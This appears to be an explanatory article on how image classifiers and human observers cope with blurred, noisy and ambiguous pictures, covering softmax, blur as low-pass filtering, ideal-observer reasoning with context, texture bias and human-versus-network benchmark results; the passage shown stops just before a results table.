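# How neural image classifiers and people handle blurred, noisy and ambiguous pictures

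## How a classifier names a picture, and what can make the picture hard

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a list of classes chosen in advance, with a score for each class. Example labels in the slides for Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, include dog, cat, truck and plane. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer. Training adjusts them bit by bit on a large set of pictures labeled with the right answers.

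An image classifier can label a blurred cat as a dog, and it can make the same mistake with a sharp picture after a change too small for most people to notice. People also hesitate over unclear pictures, but they often use context to decide, such as the cat basket the animal is lying in or the fact that it was plainly a cat a second ago. Researchers in computer vision and psychology study both classifiers and people to find out why the mistakes happen and whether training can get a network to use context to correct itself as people do.

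### From pixels to scores

A digital picture reaches the network as numbers. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high is 3,072 of them, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness. The simplest classifier multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, once for each class. Lecture slides by Batra do this for a toy picture of four pixels, with brightnesses 56, 231, 24 and 2. The cat weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the cat constant is 1.1, so the cat score is

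$$0.2\times56 - 0.5\times231 + 0.1\times24 + 2.0\times2 + 1.1 = -96.8.$$

The dog weights turn the same four pixels into 437.9, so dog beats cat by a mile. (The weights are only there for illustration.)

Applying weights directly to pixels works poorly for real cats, because a cat can sit anywhere in the frame, and a black cat and a white cat have nearly opposite pixel values. Deep networks therefore put many layers of arithmetic between the pixels and the scores. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. The first layer's input is the image, and each later layer's input is the output of the layer before it. AlexNet, an early and famous example, has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels in its first layer. *Visual Categorization Across Minds and Models* (2025) describes the usual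 progression from edges, blobs and corners in the early layers to textures and parts such as wheels, eyes and fur, and then to whole objects.

Vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the picture into patches and exchanges information among all of them, show a similar progression from early to late layers. The network that *From Edges to Depth* (2026) examines divides the picture into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. Its early layers represent local edges and texture. Its late layers specialise in distinguishing 21,000 classes and discard spatial detail that does not help with this.

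By the last step, the network has reduced the picture to a short list of features. ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, produces 512. The last step computes the same weighted sum as in the four-pixel example, with features in place of pixels. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026), which applies ResNet-18 to images made from malicious software, writes out this sum with 512 weights and one constant for each class. With three classes, cat, dog and truck, that makes 1,539 numbers.

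### From scores to probabilities

Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a picture scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.6 for dog and −1.0 for truck. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 4.95 and 0.37, which add up to 12.71. Dividing each exponential by that total gives about 58% cat, 39% dog and 3% truck.

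Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the class with the highest score always gets the highest probability. The ratio between two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, as *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows. Cat's score here is 0.4 higher than dog's, and $e^{0.4}$ is about 1.5, so cat is about 1.5 times as probable as dog, whatever the truck score is.

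Suppose a photograph of a toaster, which resembles nothing on the list, gets scores of −3.0, −3.4 and −6.0. Each score is 5 lower than before, so softmax again gives 58% cat. The percentages always add up to 100%, so unless the list includes a class for "none of these", the classifier has to divide the whole total among cat, dog and truck.

### What training on single labels rewards

In ordinary training, each picture has one correct label. The target for a cat picture is 100% cat and 0% for everything else. A formula called cross-entropy loss measures how far the output is from this target, and training changes the weights to make the loss smaller. With a single correct label, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that label. For the picture above, the loss is 0.54 if the label is cat, 0.94 if it is dog and 3.54 if it is truck, so it is much larger for a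 confident mistake than for a narrow one.

The other classes affect the loss only by taking probability away from the correct one. If the label is cat, an output of 58% cat and 39% dog has the same loss as one of 58% cat and 39% truck, because the label doesn't indicate that dog is a more reasonable mistake than truck.

In principle, this kind of training rewards a classifier for expressing uncertainty accurately. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a blurry clothing photo with a 60% chance of showing a shirt and a 40% chance of showing a T-shirt. The average loss over many such photos is lowest, at 0.67, when the output is exactly 60/40. It rises to 0.98 for an output of 90/10 and 1.85 for 99/1.

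But a training set usually contains each blurry photo once, with one label, rather than many times with different labels. A network that already gets every training picture right can still lower the loss by scaling up all its scores. Multiplying the scores in the cat example by ten raises 58% to 98%, although the answer and the evidence in the picture stay the same. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, connect this high confidence to training on carefully curated pictures with little ambiguity. The percentages alone therefore don't show how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy (called calibration), which has to be measured.

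### What blur takes away

Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of itself and the pixels around it. A Gaussian blur weights this average by a bell curve, so the pixel itself counts most, its neighbours count less with distance, and pixels more than three standard deviations away count for almost nothing. The standard deviation, σ, is measured in pixels, and a larger σ gives a stronger blur.

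The effect is easiest to see on stripes. Spatial frequency, written $f$, says how finely brightness varies across a picture; stripes that repeat every 8 pixels have a frequency of 1/8. The textbook chapter MIT's *Blur Filters* gives the factor by which a Gaussian blur shrinks each frequency as $\exp(-w^2\sigma^2/2)$, where $w$ is the frequency in radians per pixel. Since $w = 2\pi f$, this is the same as

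$$\text{share of contrast kept} = \exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2).$$

With σ = 2.5 pixels, stripes 8 pixels apart keep about 15% of their contrast, stripes 16 pixels apart keep 62%, and stripes 40 pixels apart keep about 93%. Contrast falls steeply as the stripes get closer together or the blur increases, because both $f$ and σ are squared in the formula. Doubling the blur to σ = 5 leaves the 8-pixel stripes with 0.04% of their contrast and the 40-pixel stripes with 73%.

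Blur erases the texture of a cat's fur before the outline of its body. In an ordinary photograph, the strokes of fur repeat every few pixels, while the body spans dozens or hundreds. Blur turns the body's sharp edge into a gradual transition, but the overall shape remains. An operation that removes fine detail and keeps coarse structure is called a low-pass filter.

The effect of a blur also depends on how large the cat appears in the picture, because σ is measured in pixels. If the cat appears five times larger, a fur pattern that repeated every 8 pixels now repeats every 40, and the same blur barely changes it.

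A Gaussian blur always takes more contrast from finer detail, but some other blurs don't. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours on either side, for example, erases stripes that repeat every 3 pixels but leaves a third of the contrast in finer stripes that repeat every 2, with light and dark swapped. Noise, the other common defect, adds fine variation that was never in the scene. Blurring a noisy picture removes much of the noise, as MIT illustrates, but it also removes real detail.

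### Corrupted, ambiguous, unfamiliar or altered on purpose

A picture can be hard to classify for at least four reasons, and these call for different responses.

A corruption degrades a picture without changing what it shows. A sharp photograph of a cat, for example, still shows a cat after it is blurred with σ = 2.5. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts 19 types of corruption in ImageNet-C, a standard collection of degraded photographs. These types are grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. The paper calls them safe because they preserve the true label, even when they change the pixel values greatly.

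An ambiguous picture leaves more than one class plausible, even to a careful observer, because it lacks the information needed for a sure answer. A photograph of a small furry animal curled up with its back to the camera can be ambiguous even if it is perfectly sharp, because the face and ears are hidden. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines an input $x$ as truly ambiguous if $P(c \mid x) > 0$ for more than one class $c$, where $P$ describes the world and not any network's output. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) shows an example from CIFAR-10, a widely used set of tiny pictures in ten classes. The picture is labelled dog, but it could just as well be a cat.

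An out-of-distribution input is a picture of a kind, or from a class, that the training data did not contain. Suppose a classifier was trained only on photographs of cats and dogs and can answer only "cat" or "dog". A charcoal drawing of a cat is a new kind of picture for it, but a person has no doubt what the drawing shows, and "cat" is still the right answer. Neither label is right for a photograph of a fox, so the best response would be to refuse to choose one. Wang and Nalisnick call the first case covariate shift (same classes, different-looking pictures) and the second concept shift (different classes).

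An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. For example, the classifier may label a photograph as a dog when a person can still clearly see a cat. The alteration can look like faint random noise, but according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the attacker computes it by looking for the changes that move the classifier's scores most. Attackers often compute it for one particular network, so calling a picture adversarial makes little sense without naming the classifier.

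Researchers differ on which pictures count as out-of-distribution. Weiss and colleagues include corrupted and adversarial pictures, because the training set contained too little like them. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) likewise classes corruption as natural distribution shift and adversarial attack as malicious distribution shift. This broad grouping is reasonable, but it puts a picture taken through a foggy windscreen in the same category as a deliberate attack, and the narrower names are more useful for comparing people with networks.

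Corrupted and ambiguous pictures are hard to separate because, as Wang and Nalisnick point out, corruption can itself make a picture ambiguous. This is consistent with the idea that corruptions preserve the label. The label records which animal was in front of the camera, and blur does not change that, even when it removes the detail anyone would need to identify the animal. The distinction matters for scoring. If a heavily blurred picture is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, an experimenter who marks answers against the original label will count half of them as errors, even though no observer, human or machine, could have done better from that picture alone.

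A classifier's output does not show why a picture is hard to classify. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains that, with two classes, a 50/50 output can mean either that both classes fit the input equally well or that the training data held too little evidence about similar inputs.

Weiss and colleagues use a medical example to show why it matters what makes a picture hard. A program looks for cancer in ultrasound pictures. If a patient has a kind of implant that was rare in the training set, a human expert can label the picture, and the developers can add it to the training data. If the picture is of a familiar kind but doesn't contain enough information to decide, more training won't help, and the useful output is an accurate probability, so that the patient can choose whether to have further tests. If somebody has loaded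 a picture that isn't an ultrasound, the program should give no answer.

### Context, and what counts as recovery

When an object in a picture is ambiguous, the missing information has to come from context. Context is information from outside the object itself: the scene, nearby objects, earlier frames of a video, the place and the time. Contextual recovery means using context to turn a wrong or uncertain identification into a right one.

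The animal in the picture with 58% for cat and 39% for dog might be on a lead. Its appearance alone gave odds of about 1.5 to 1 for cat. If leads appear twenty times as often with dogs as with cats, dividing by twenty makes the odds about 13 to 1 for dog, or 93%. If the animal is a dog, the lead has corrected the classifier's answer. The calculation assumes that the lead and the blurry shape are independent evidence, and that cats and dogs are about as common in the world as in the training pictures. The lead adds 3.0 to the dog score, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0 and softmax turns addition into multiplication.

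If a much clearer picture gives odds of 100 to 1 for cat, and that animal is also on a lead, the odds drop to 5 to 1 and the answer is still cat. Recovery differs here from guessing the usual answer, which doesn't take the animal itself into account. A classifier that outputs "dog" whenever there is a lead would get the blurred dog right but the clear cat wrong.

A classifier's usual answer can come from how common each label was in training rather than from the scene. In the training set behind the *Courtroom Analogy* example, cats were more common than dogs, so a classifier could answer "cat" for anything unclear and be right fairly often.

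Guessing an unclear object from its surroundings can give high accuracy on everyday pictures because, for example, most animals on leads are dogs. High accuracy with context present is therefore weak evidence that the object itself was recovered from the unclear picture. An experimenter needs to test the same unclear object with and without its surroundings, and count both the wrong answers that context corrects and the right answers that it makes wrong. The test should also include pictures whose context suggests the wrong answer, such as a cat on a lead.

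## Theory: what a blurred picture still tells, and why networks miss it

When a network labels a blurred cat as a dog, the blur may have erased the details that distinguish the two animals, or the network may have failed to use the details that remained. Vision scientists use an ideal observer to separate these possibilities. *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye* quotes Geisler's definition of an ideal observer as a hypothetical device that performs a task as well as the available information allows. Its errors are therefore due to missing information, and any additional errors by a person or a network come from how they reach the decision. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* describes separating these two sources of error as the purpose of the method.

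### Combining the animal with its surroundings

The ideal observer uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each class is. Let $x$ stand for the pixels of the animal and $s$ for its surroundings. For cat against dog, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{cat}\mid x,s)}{P(\text{dog}\mid x,s)}=\frac{P(\text{cat})}{P(\text{dog})}\times\frac{P(x\mid\text{cat})}{P(x\mid\text{dog})}\times\frac{P(s\mid\text{cat})}{P(s\mid\text{dog})}.$$

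The first factor on the right is how common cats are compared with dogs. The second is how much more often cats produce pixels like these than dogs do, and the third is the same ratio for the surroundings.

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a blurred animal's appearance favours cat over dog by 3 to 2. The animal is on a leash, and leashes are nine times as common with dogs as with cats. The odds for cat are then 3/2 × 1/9 = 1/6, so the animal is a dog with a probability of about 86%. If the picture is sharp and the animal's appearance favours cat by 200 to 1, the same leash leaves the odds for cat at 200/9, or about 22 to 1, so the animal is a cat with a probability of about 96%.

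The lead divides the odds for cat by nine in both pictures, which lowers the probability of cat from 60% to 14% in the blurred one and from 99.5% to 96% in the sharp one. Context should therefore matter most when the object is unclear, and the ideal observer needs no extra rule for this. Blur brings the odds based on the animal alone closer to even, so the surroundings determine the answer.

This works only if the network also weighs the evidence from the animal correctly. An overconfident network that wrongly scores the blurred animal at 200 to 1 for cat could give the lead exactly the right weight and still answer "cat".

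The formula also assumes that object and surroundings are independent once the class is fixed. If you already know the animal is a dog, learning that it is on a lead should not change what you expect its pixels to look like. In reality it changes this slightly, because dogs on leads are mostly standing or walking, which is part of the reason an upright outline suggests a dog. Counting both the outline and the lead at full strength therefore counts some of the evidence twice, which makes the 86% a bit too high.

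Torralba, in *Contextual Modulation of Target Saliency*, calls this assumption "a convenient approximation" for cases where the description of the object fixes its appearance. That description has to include size and pose as well as class. In Torralba's example, someone looking down a highway mostly sees the backs of cars, while someone facing the buildings across a street mostly sees the sides of cars. The surroundings affect how a car's pixels should look, but mainly through the car's pose and size.

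Torralba, Murphy and Freeman make a related simplification in *Using the forest to see the trees*. Their car detector treats objects as independent of one another once the type of scene is fixed, which they admit is "not strictly true". It still roughly follows the formula, lowering the scores of confident detections in unlikely places and raising the scores of weak ones in likely places.

### The cat on the lead

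The rule can misclassify a real cat on a lead. Suppose that in 1,000 blurred pictures, the animal's appearance favours cat over dog by 3 to 2. If that evidence is accurate, 600 show cats and 400 show dogs. Suppose also that 45% of the dogs and 5% of the cats are on leads.

| | Cats | Dogs | Best answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a lead | 30 | 180 | dog | 30 |
| No lead | 570 | 220 | cat | 220 |

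An observer who uses only the animal makes the fewest errors, 400, by always answering "cat". Using the lead reduces the errors to 250, because it corrects the answer for 180 dogs and makes it wrong for 30 cats.

The ideal observer gets all 30 of those cats wrong. No rule based on the same information does better overall, because answering "cat" for the animals on leads would get those 30 cats right but 180 dogs wrong. So when a network labels a blurred cat on a lead "dog", that is no sign of a defect. The same mistake on a sharp picture is a sign of one, because the animal's appearance is then much stronger evidence than the lead.

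"Best" here means fewest errors. *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data* lists a loss function, which sets how bad each kind of error is, as a separate ingredient of the ideal observer. If calling a cat a dog were ten times as bad as calling a dog a cat, the best answer for every animal on a lead would be "cat", because calling 180 dogs cats would be less bad than calling 30 cats dogs.

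### Irreducible error

The 250 errors that remain are irreducible. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, define irreducible error (usually called the Bayes error) as the lowest expected error that any classifier can achieve. With two classes, it is the average of the smaller class probability over all pictures:

$$\text{irreducible error}=\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{P(\text{cat}\mid\text{picture}),\;P(\text{dog}\mid\text{picture})\}\big].$$

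It is zero only if no picture leaves both classes possible. Some confusion between cats and dogs is therefore correct behaviour given the pixels.

The limit depends on the information the observer has. In the example, it is 40% for the animal alone and 25% for the animal with its surroundings. A classifier that ignores the lead and gives every animal a 60% chance of being a cat is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the animals are cats, but it makes 150 avoidable errors. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make the general point in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that good calibration is necessary for having the true probabilities but doesn't guarantee them.

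Nobody knows the true class probabilities for real photographs. Ishida and colleagues approximated them by asking many people to label each picture and taking the share of votes for each class. They concluded that a vision transformer had reached or nearly reached the limit on standard sets of small pictures.

Ushio and colleagues point out a problem with this. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the estimated limit was higher than the error rate the transformer achieved, which is impossible for a true limit. They attribute this to the labels. The pictures came from web searches for each class name, so the original labels were effectively assigned before the pictures were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The 47 to 63 votes per picture came from people looking at the shrunken versions. If the original labels are the standard, those people had more doubt than the small pictures required, so human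 disagreement is an unreliable stand-in for irreducible error.

Human performance is more useful as a minimum. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked whether networks did badly on blurred and noisy pictures because the pictures had lost the information needed to recognize them or because of something in the networks. They gave 15 people and three networks of the time the same distorted photographs of ten dog breeds. The people did better, so the pictures must still have contained information that the networks failed to use. But a network that matches people may still fall well short of the ideal, because people may too.

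### Why cat and dog suffer more than cat and truck

Cats and dogs have a similar body plan and differ mostly in smaller things, such as the muzzle, ears and fur. A truck differs from both in its whole outline. Since blur removes fine detail first, it removes the evidence that separates cat from dog long before the evidence that separates cat from truck. A sharp picture of a cat might favour cat over dog by 200 to 1 and cat over truck by a million to 1. A blur that reduces the first ratio to 3 to 2 could easily leave the second in the thousands.

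Ashtiani, Kheradpisheh and colleagues (2017), in *Object Categorization in Finer Levels Relies More on Higher Spatial Frequencies*, tested this idea with pictures of ducks, pigeons, cats, dogs and cars. People saw each picture for 12.5 milliseconds, in some experiments with only its low, middle or high spatial frequencies. The low frequencies were enough to tell an animal from a car, but not a bird from a cat or dog, or a duck from a pigeon. Accuracy on the last two tasks rose as the frequencies got higher. The study didn't test telling cats from dogs, but that task surely belongs with the finer ones.

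Two simple computer models produced the same pattern when trained and tested on pictures filtered in the same way. This suggests that the pattern comes from the information in each frequency band rather than from a peculiarity of human vision.

*Task and Spatial Frequency Modulations of Object Processing*, however, describes an experiment in which removing fine detail impaired the naming of everyday categories such as "dog" as much as removing coarse detail did.

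We can use this to tell whether a network's mistakes come from lost information. As blur increases, an ideal observer confuses cats with dogs, foxes and other similar animals well before it confuses them with trucks. If a network starts labelling moderately blurred cats as trucks, lost information doesn't explain the mistake.

### Training on sharp pictures

One explanation for the avoidable errors is that most training pictures are sharp. Suppose a network has a feature that responds to fur, with high values for cats and dogs and values near zero for trucks. In sharp photographs, a value near zero is good evidence against an animal, and training sets the weights accordingly. Blur also pushes the value towards zero. The same weights then lower the score for "cat", although in a blurred picture the value would be near zero for both a cat and a truck. An ideal observer allows for the blur and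 draws no conclusion from the missing fur.

Dodge and Karam proposed more generally that training fits a network to the statistics of its training pictures, so it does badly when those statistics change. Their unadapted networks assigned most of the heavily distorted pictures to one or two of the ten breeds, which looks much more like the result of misread features than of sensible guessing.

People's visual experience differs from the training networks get. In *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, Jang proposes that people become robust by constantly seeing blur, noise and partly hidden objects. Jang suggests that frequent blur in particular may teach the visual system to rely more on overall shape and less on local texture.

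If this explanation is right, adding blurred pictures to the training set should remove much of the gap between networks and people on blurred pictures. Training on a collection large and varied enough to include many bad photographs should do the same. But learning how blur changes the look of fur doesn't teach a network how noise changes it, so training on one corruption may not help with another. A network that was trained only on sharp pictures and still matched people on blurred ones would be strong evidence against the explanation.

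### Reliance on texture

A second explanation is that networks rely more on texture than on shape, even when the picture is perfect. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic experiment. A program copied the surface appearance of one picture onto the outlines of another, producing 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture suggest different classes. The best-known one shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a larger relative of the ResNet-18 in the previous section, gave 64% for Indian elephant, and its top three answers included no kind of cat.

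Ten people classified the same hybrids. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's. The other three networks ranged from 17% to 43%.

The training data help to explain why. ImageNet, the photograph collection these networks learned from, has 1,000 classes. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network restricted to patches 9 pixels wide had the right class among its top five answers for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 93% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. A patch that small can't contain the outline of most objects. If fur alone is usually enough to identify a cat, training puts little pressure on a network to learn the cat's overall shape.

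Blur degrades this kind of detail, so if the texture explanation is right, blur should hurt networks more than people. Training a network to use shape should also help. The same experimenters tried this by repainting the whole training set in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. ResNet-50's shape choices rose to 81%, and the network became more robust to nearly every distortion they tested.

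The exception was blur, where the network got worse. They suggest that the paintings contained too much fine detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges. Shape and coarse detail are evidently different things, because a network that finds outlines by their sharp edges is using shape, yet blur still degrades the edges it uses.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the experiment's design. The "texture" in the hybrids included colour and bits of contour. It filled the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage in networks that add up evidence from the whole frame. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

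They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They removed texture by smoothing surfaces with a filter that mostly preserves edges, and broke up shape by cutting each picture into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the tiles. Twenty people and a dozen networks classified the results. The table shows the share of original accuracy that remained. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with text.

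| | Texture smoothed | Tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
| CLIP | 95% | 76% |

Shuffling leaves the texture inside each tile alone, so a network that really went by texture should have coped with it better than people did. The basic ResNet-50 coped far worse. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape, meaning parts of objects rather than surfaces. (The tile borders add artificial edges of their own, which may account for some of the damage.)

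The older networks depended more on fine detail than people do, but the results contradict the stronger claim that these networks rely on texture and little else. Smoothing reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth and people's by only 2%, with a filter that roughly halved the measured texture and kept most of the edges. Ordinary blur damages edges more. The networks in the two ResNet-50 rows share a design, so the difference between them shows how much of the dependence on fine detail came from training.

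The 22% figure is mostly out of date for current networks. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested a large CLIP model that chose shape 60% of the time. Blurring the test pictures with σ = 2.5 pixels, without retraining the model, raised its shape choices to 96%, the same as people's. Its accuracy on a benchmark made up mostly of distorted pictures fell from 78% to 72%, which was the human average. The model could already use shape but used texture when it was available, and the drop in accuracy shows that the fine detail had helped it classify the pictures.

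### Shortcuts

Relying on texture may be one example of a "shortcut", which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In its training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scores very well on new pictures arranged the same way, but does no better than chance once the stars and moons can appear anywhere, because it learned their positions and ignored their shapes.

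Nothing in the training set showed that this was the wrong rule to learn, because shape, position and even the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) all separate the two classes. A test set with the same arrangement can't reveal which of these features the network uses. According to this paper, cross-entropy loss makes this worse because it encourages a network to stop learning once it finds a simple feature that works. Some shortcuts are patterns that people can barely see, which is one proposed link to adversarial examples.

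Photographs can mislead networks in the same way. Cows usually stand on grass, and networks have failed to recognise a cow on a beach. One network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Collecting more photographs doesn't necessarily help, because most of the cows in those will be standing on grass too.

Grass is also good context, and the ideal observer would multiply the evidence from it by the evidence from the cow. A classifier that has learned a shortcut uses the grass and ignores the cow. The classifier in the previous section that outputs "dog" whenever there is a lead has learned this kind of shortcut. Only sharp pictures of cats on leads reveal it, because Bayes' rule also gives "dog" when the picture is blurred.

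Shortcut learning therefore predicts large failures on clear pictures whenever the usual pairing of object and cue is broken. Its prediction for blurred pictures depends on the shortcut. A network that relies on fur should do badly on them, while one that relies on the background may do well without recognizing the object, since a lawn is still green when it is out of focus.

### Labels that never express doubt

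The last explanation is that the training targets don't always reflect how ambiguous a picture is. If somebody blurs a photograph of a cat until the evidence favours cat by only 3 to 2, then adds it to the training set with its old label, the target is still 100% cat. The original CIFAR-10 labels have a similar problem because they effectively describe much larger pictures than the ones the network receives. Such labels are the same for an obvious cat and a doubtful one, and the training described in the previous section rewards a network for fitting both with near certainty.

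Scaling up the scores need not reduce accuracy on the animal alone, because it leaves every answer the same. It does harm when there is context to add, because the lead can no longer outweigh the inflated evidence for cat.

If the main problem is that training labels express no doubt, networks should be too confident on blurred pictures. Training on soft labels, which spread probability over several classes, should then improve their confidence more than their accuracy. It should also let an object's surroundings change a network's answer more easily when the picture is blurred. It should do little for a network that labels blurred cats as trucks.

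## Accuracy when people and networks see the same degraded pictures

The best networks no longer do worse than people on blurred and noisy pictures, at least in the usual kind of test, where people and networks see the same degraded pictures and choose an answer from the same short list. Networks clearly did worse in 2017, and the explanations in the previous section all start from that difference.

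### People well ahead in 2017

In Dodge and Karam's dog-breed experiment, participants worked online, looked at each picture for as long as they liked, and could call up sharp examples of any breed while deciding. They typically spent six seconds on each sharp picture and identified the breed correctly in 93% of them. The blur ranged from σ = 2 to 10 pixels, and the noise had a standard deviation of 40 to 200, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

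People saw each picture first in its most degraded version, and saw a milder version later only if they answered wrong. This kept them from recognising a blurred dog because they had already seen it sharp. A right answer also counted as correct for all the milder versions, so a lucky guess at the strongest level counted at every level. The networks were tested the same way.

People did much better than the networks under both blur and noise. Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network a bit further, narrowed the gap, but most of it remained even though half the fine-tuning pictures were distorted. Fine-tuning used only 250 photographs, 25 of each breed, so the result is weak evidence of what a network could learn from a large collection of distorted pictures.

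Later that year, Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, cut the viewing time to 100 milliseconds, too short for an eye movement. Eight people in a laboratory sorted pictures into eight easy classes, such as butterfly, elephant and llama, and got 99.3% of the sharp pictures right. People still did far better on distorted pictures than networks trained only on sharp ones. Networks fine-tuned on distorted pictures came close to people at most levels of distortion and fell behind only at the strongest. The gap was smaller than before, but it's hard to say why, because people had less time and the classes were also easier. Dodge and Karam suggest that colour alone may be enough to identify some of these animals.

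Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, used pictures from 16 everyday classes, including cat, dog and truck. Each picture stayed on the screen for 200 milliseconds. A mask of strong random noise then replaced it, and the participant had 1.5 seconds to click on an answer. Three to five people took part in each experiment, for 39,680 trials in all. The experiments tested noise, low contrast, loss of colour and a distortion that makes objects look as if they are at the edge of vision, but they didn't test blur.

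Noise produced the largest difference between people and networks. A small amount of it (a width of 0.1 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) lowered people's accuracy from 80.5% to 75.1%. VGG-16, the best of the three networks, fell from 89.9% to 44.0%, and AlexNet fell from 70.0% to 19.3%. With more noise, AlexNet labeled 92% of pictures "bottle", much as the networks in the dog-breed experiment had settled on one or two breeds.

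People were not more accurate than the networks in every condition. VGG-16 handled low contrast about as well as people did, and at 1% contrast it still got 17.5% right when people were only guessing. The networks also did better on undistorted colour pictures. People sometimes mistook cats for dogs even in these sharp photographs. They called 11.7% of the cats dogs and identified 77.5% correctly, while VGG-16 identified 96.8% correctly. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that some photographs show a small animal in the background, which is hard to identify in a fifth of a second.

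### The best networks catch up

The same laboratory turned this procedure into a benchmark called model-vs-human. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of pictures. Twelve of the sets contain photographs degraded by different amounts, for example with noise or blur. The other five contain sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs repainted in other styles, and the hybrids of shape and texture, such as the cat with an elephant's skin. As before, there are 16 classes, and each picture appears for 200 milliseconds before a mask.

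The experimenters ran 52 networks on the same pictures. The best vision transformer, trained on 14 million pictures, had a higher average accuracy than people across the 17 sets, although the networks still made errors on different pictures than people did. More training data helped more than a newer design. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures were more accurate than a small vision transformer trained on about a million. This fits the explanation that many of the earlier errors came from training on a fairly small collection of mostly sharp photographs.

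The human scores, however, come from a single glance. The mask is meant to limit the influence of the brain's many feedback connections, which carry signals from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. This makes the comparison with networks that process a picture in one pass fairer. Geirhos and colleagues say that the best models exceed "human feedforward performance" rather than human vision in general. A person holding a blurred photograph can look again, compare one part with another and work out what is likely from the scene.

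Participants also have to choose one of the 16 classes, even when they are unsure. Someone who has narrowed a picture down to cat or dog will be right about half the time by guessing, and the score doesn't distinguish these guesses from confident answers. The list of classes is also a large hint, because the only animals in the 2017 version were bear, cat, bird, elephant and dog. A small furry blur was therefore almost certainly a cat or a dog.

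The photographs mostly show one main object near the middle, and on the screen they were less than 6 cm across, viewed from about a metre away. They include some background, but there are no earlier frames, no wider scene and no information about the place or time. People therefore have little opportunity to use context to work out what a degraded picture shows, and a network that matches them on this benchmark has matched them only at naming an object from a brief look. The benchmark also can't measure how much the background helped, because the experimenters didn't remove it from some of the pictures for comparison.

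The choice of distortion strengths can also affect whether people or networks are more accurate, because an average over a few strengths can miss the range in which only networks fail. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, applied 14 corruptions over the whole range from the original picture to one with no visible information left. They found a larger human lead than earlier benchmarks had shown.

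### Six distortions that the web doesn't contain

By the 2020s many models were learning from enormous collections of pictures taken from the web, such as LAION, which contain plenty of blurred and noisy ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six distortions so artificial that the models had probably never met them in training:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of a grid with a small photograph of a similar colour.
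- Vertical Lines redraws the picture in short coloured strokes.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and pulls its colours apart.
- Luminance Checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.
- Geometric Shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and so on.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs.

Each distortion comes in five strengths. There are 16 classes, including cat and dog, with 273 photographs in each.

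Nineteen students classified 600 pictures each, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, long enough to look around it, and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They earned a bonus for every block in which they got more than 90% of the pictures right. Each student worked on only two of the distortions, so about six people saw each distortion.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. "Best model" means the highest score in that row among the 18 models with detailed results, so it isn't always the same model. The last two columns show a large CLIP-based vision transformer before and after fine-tuning on these distortions.

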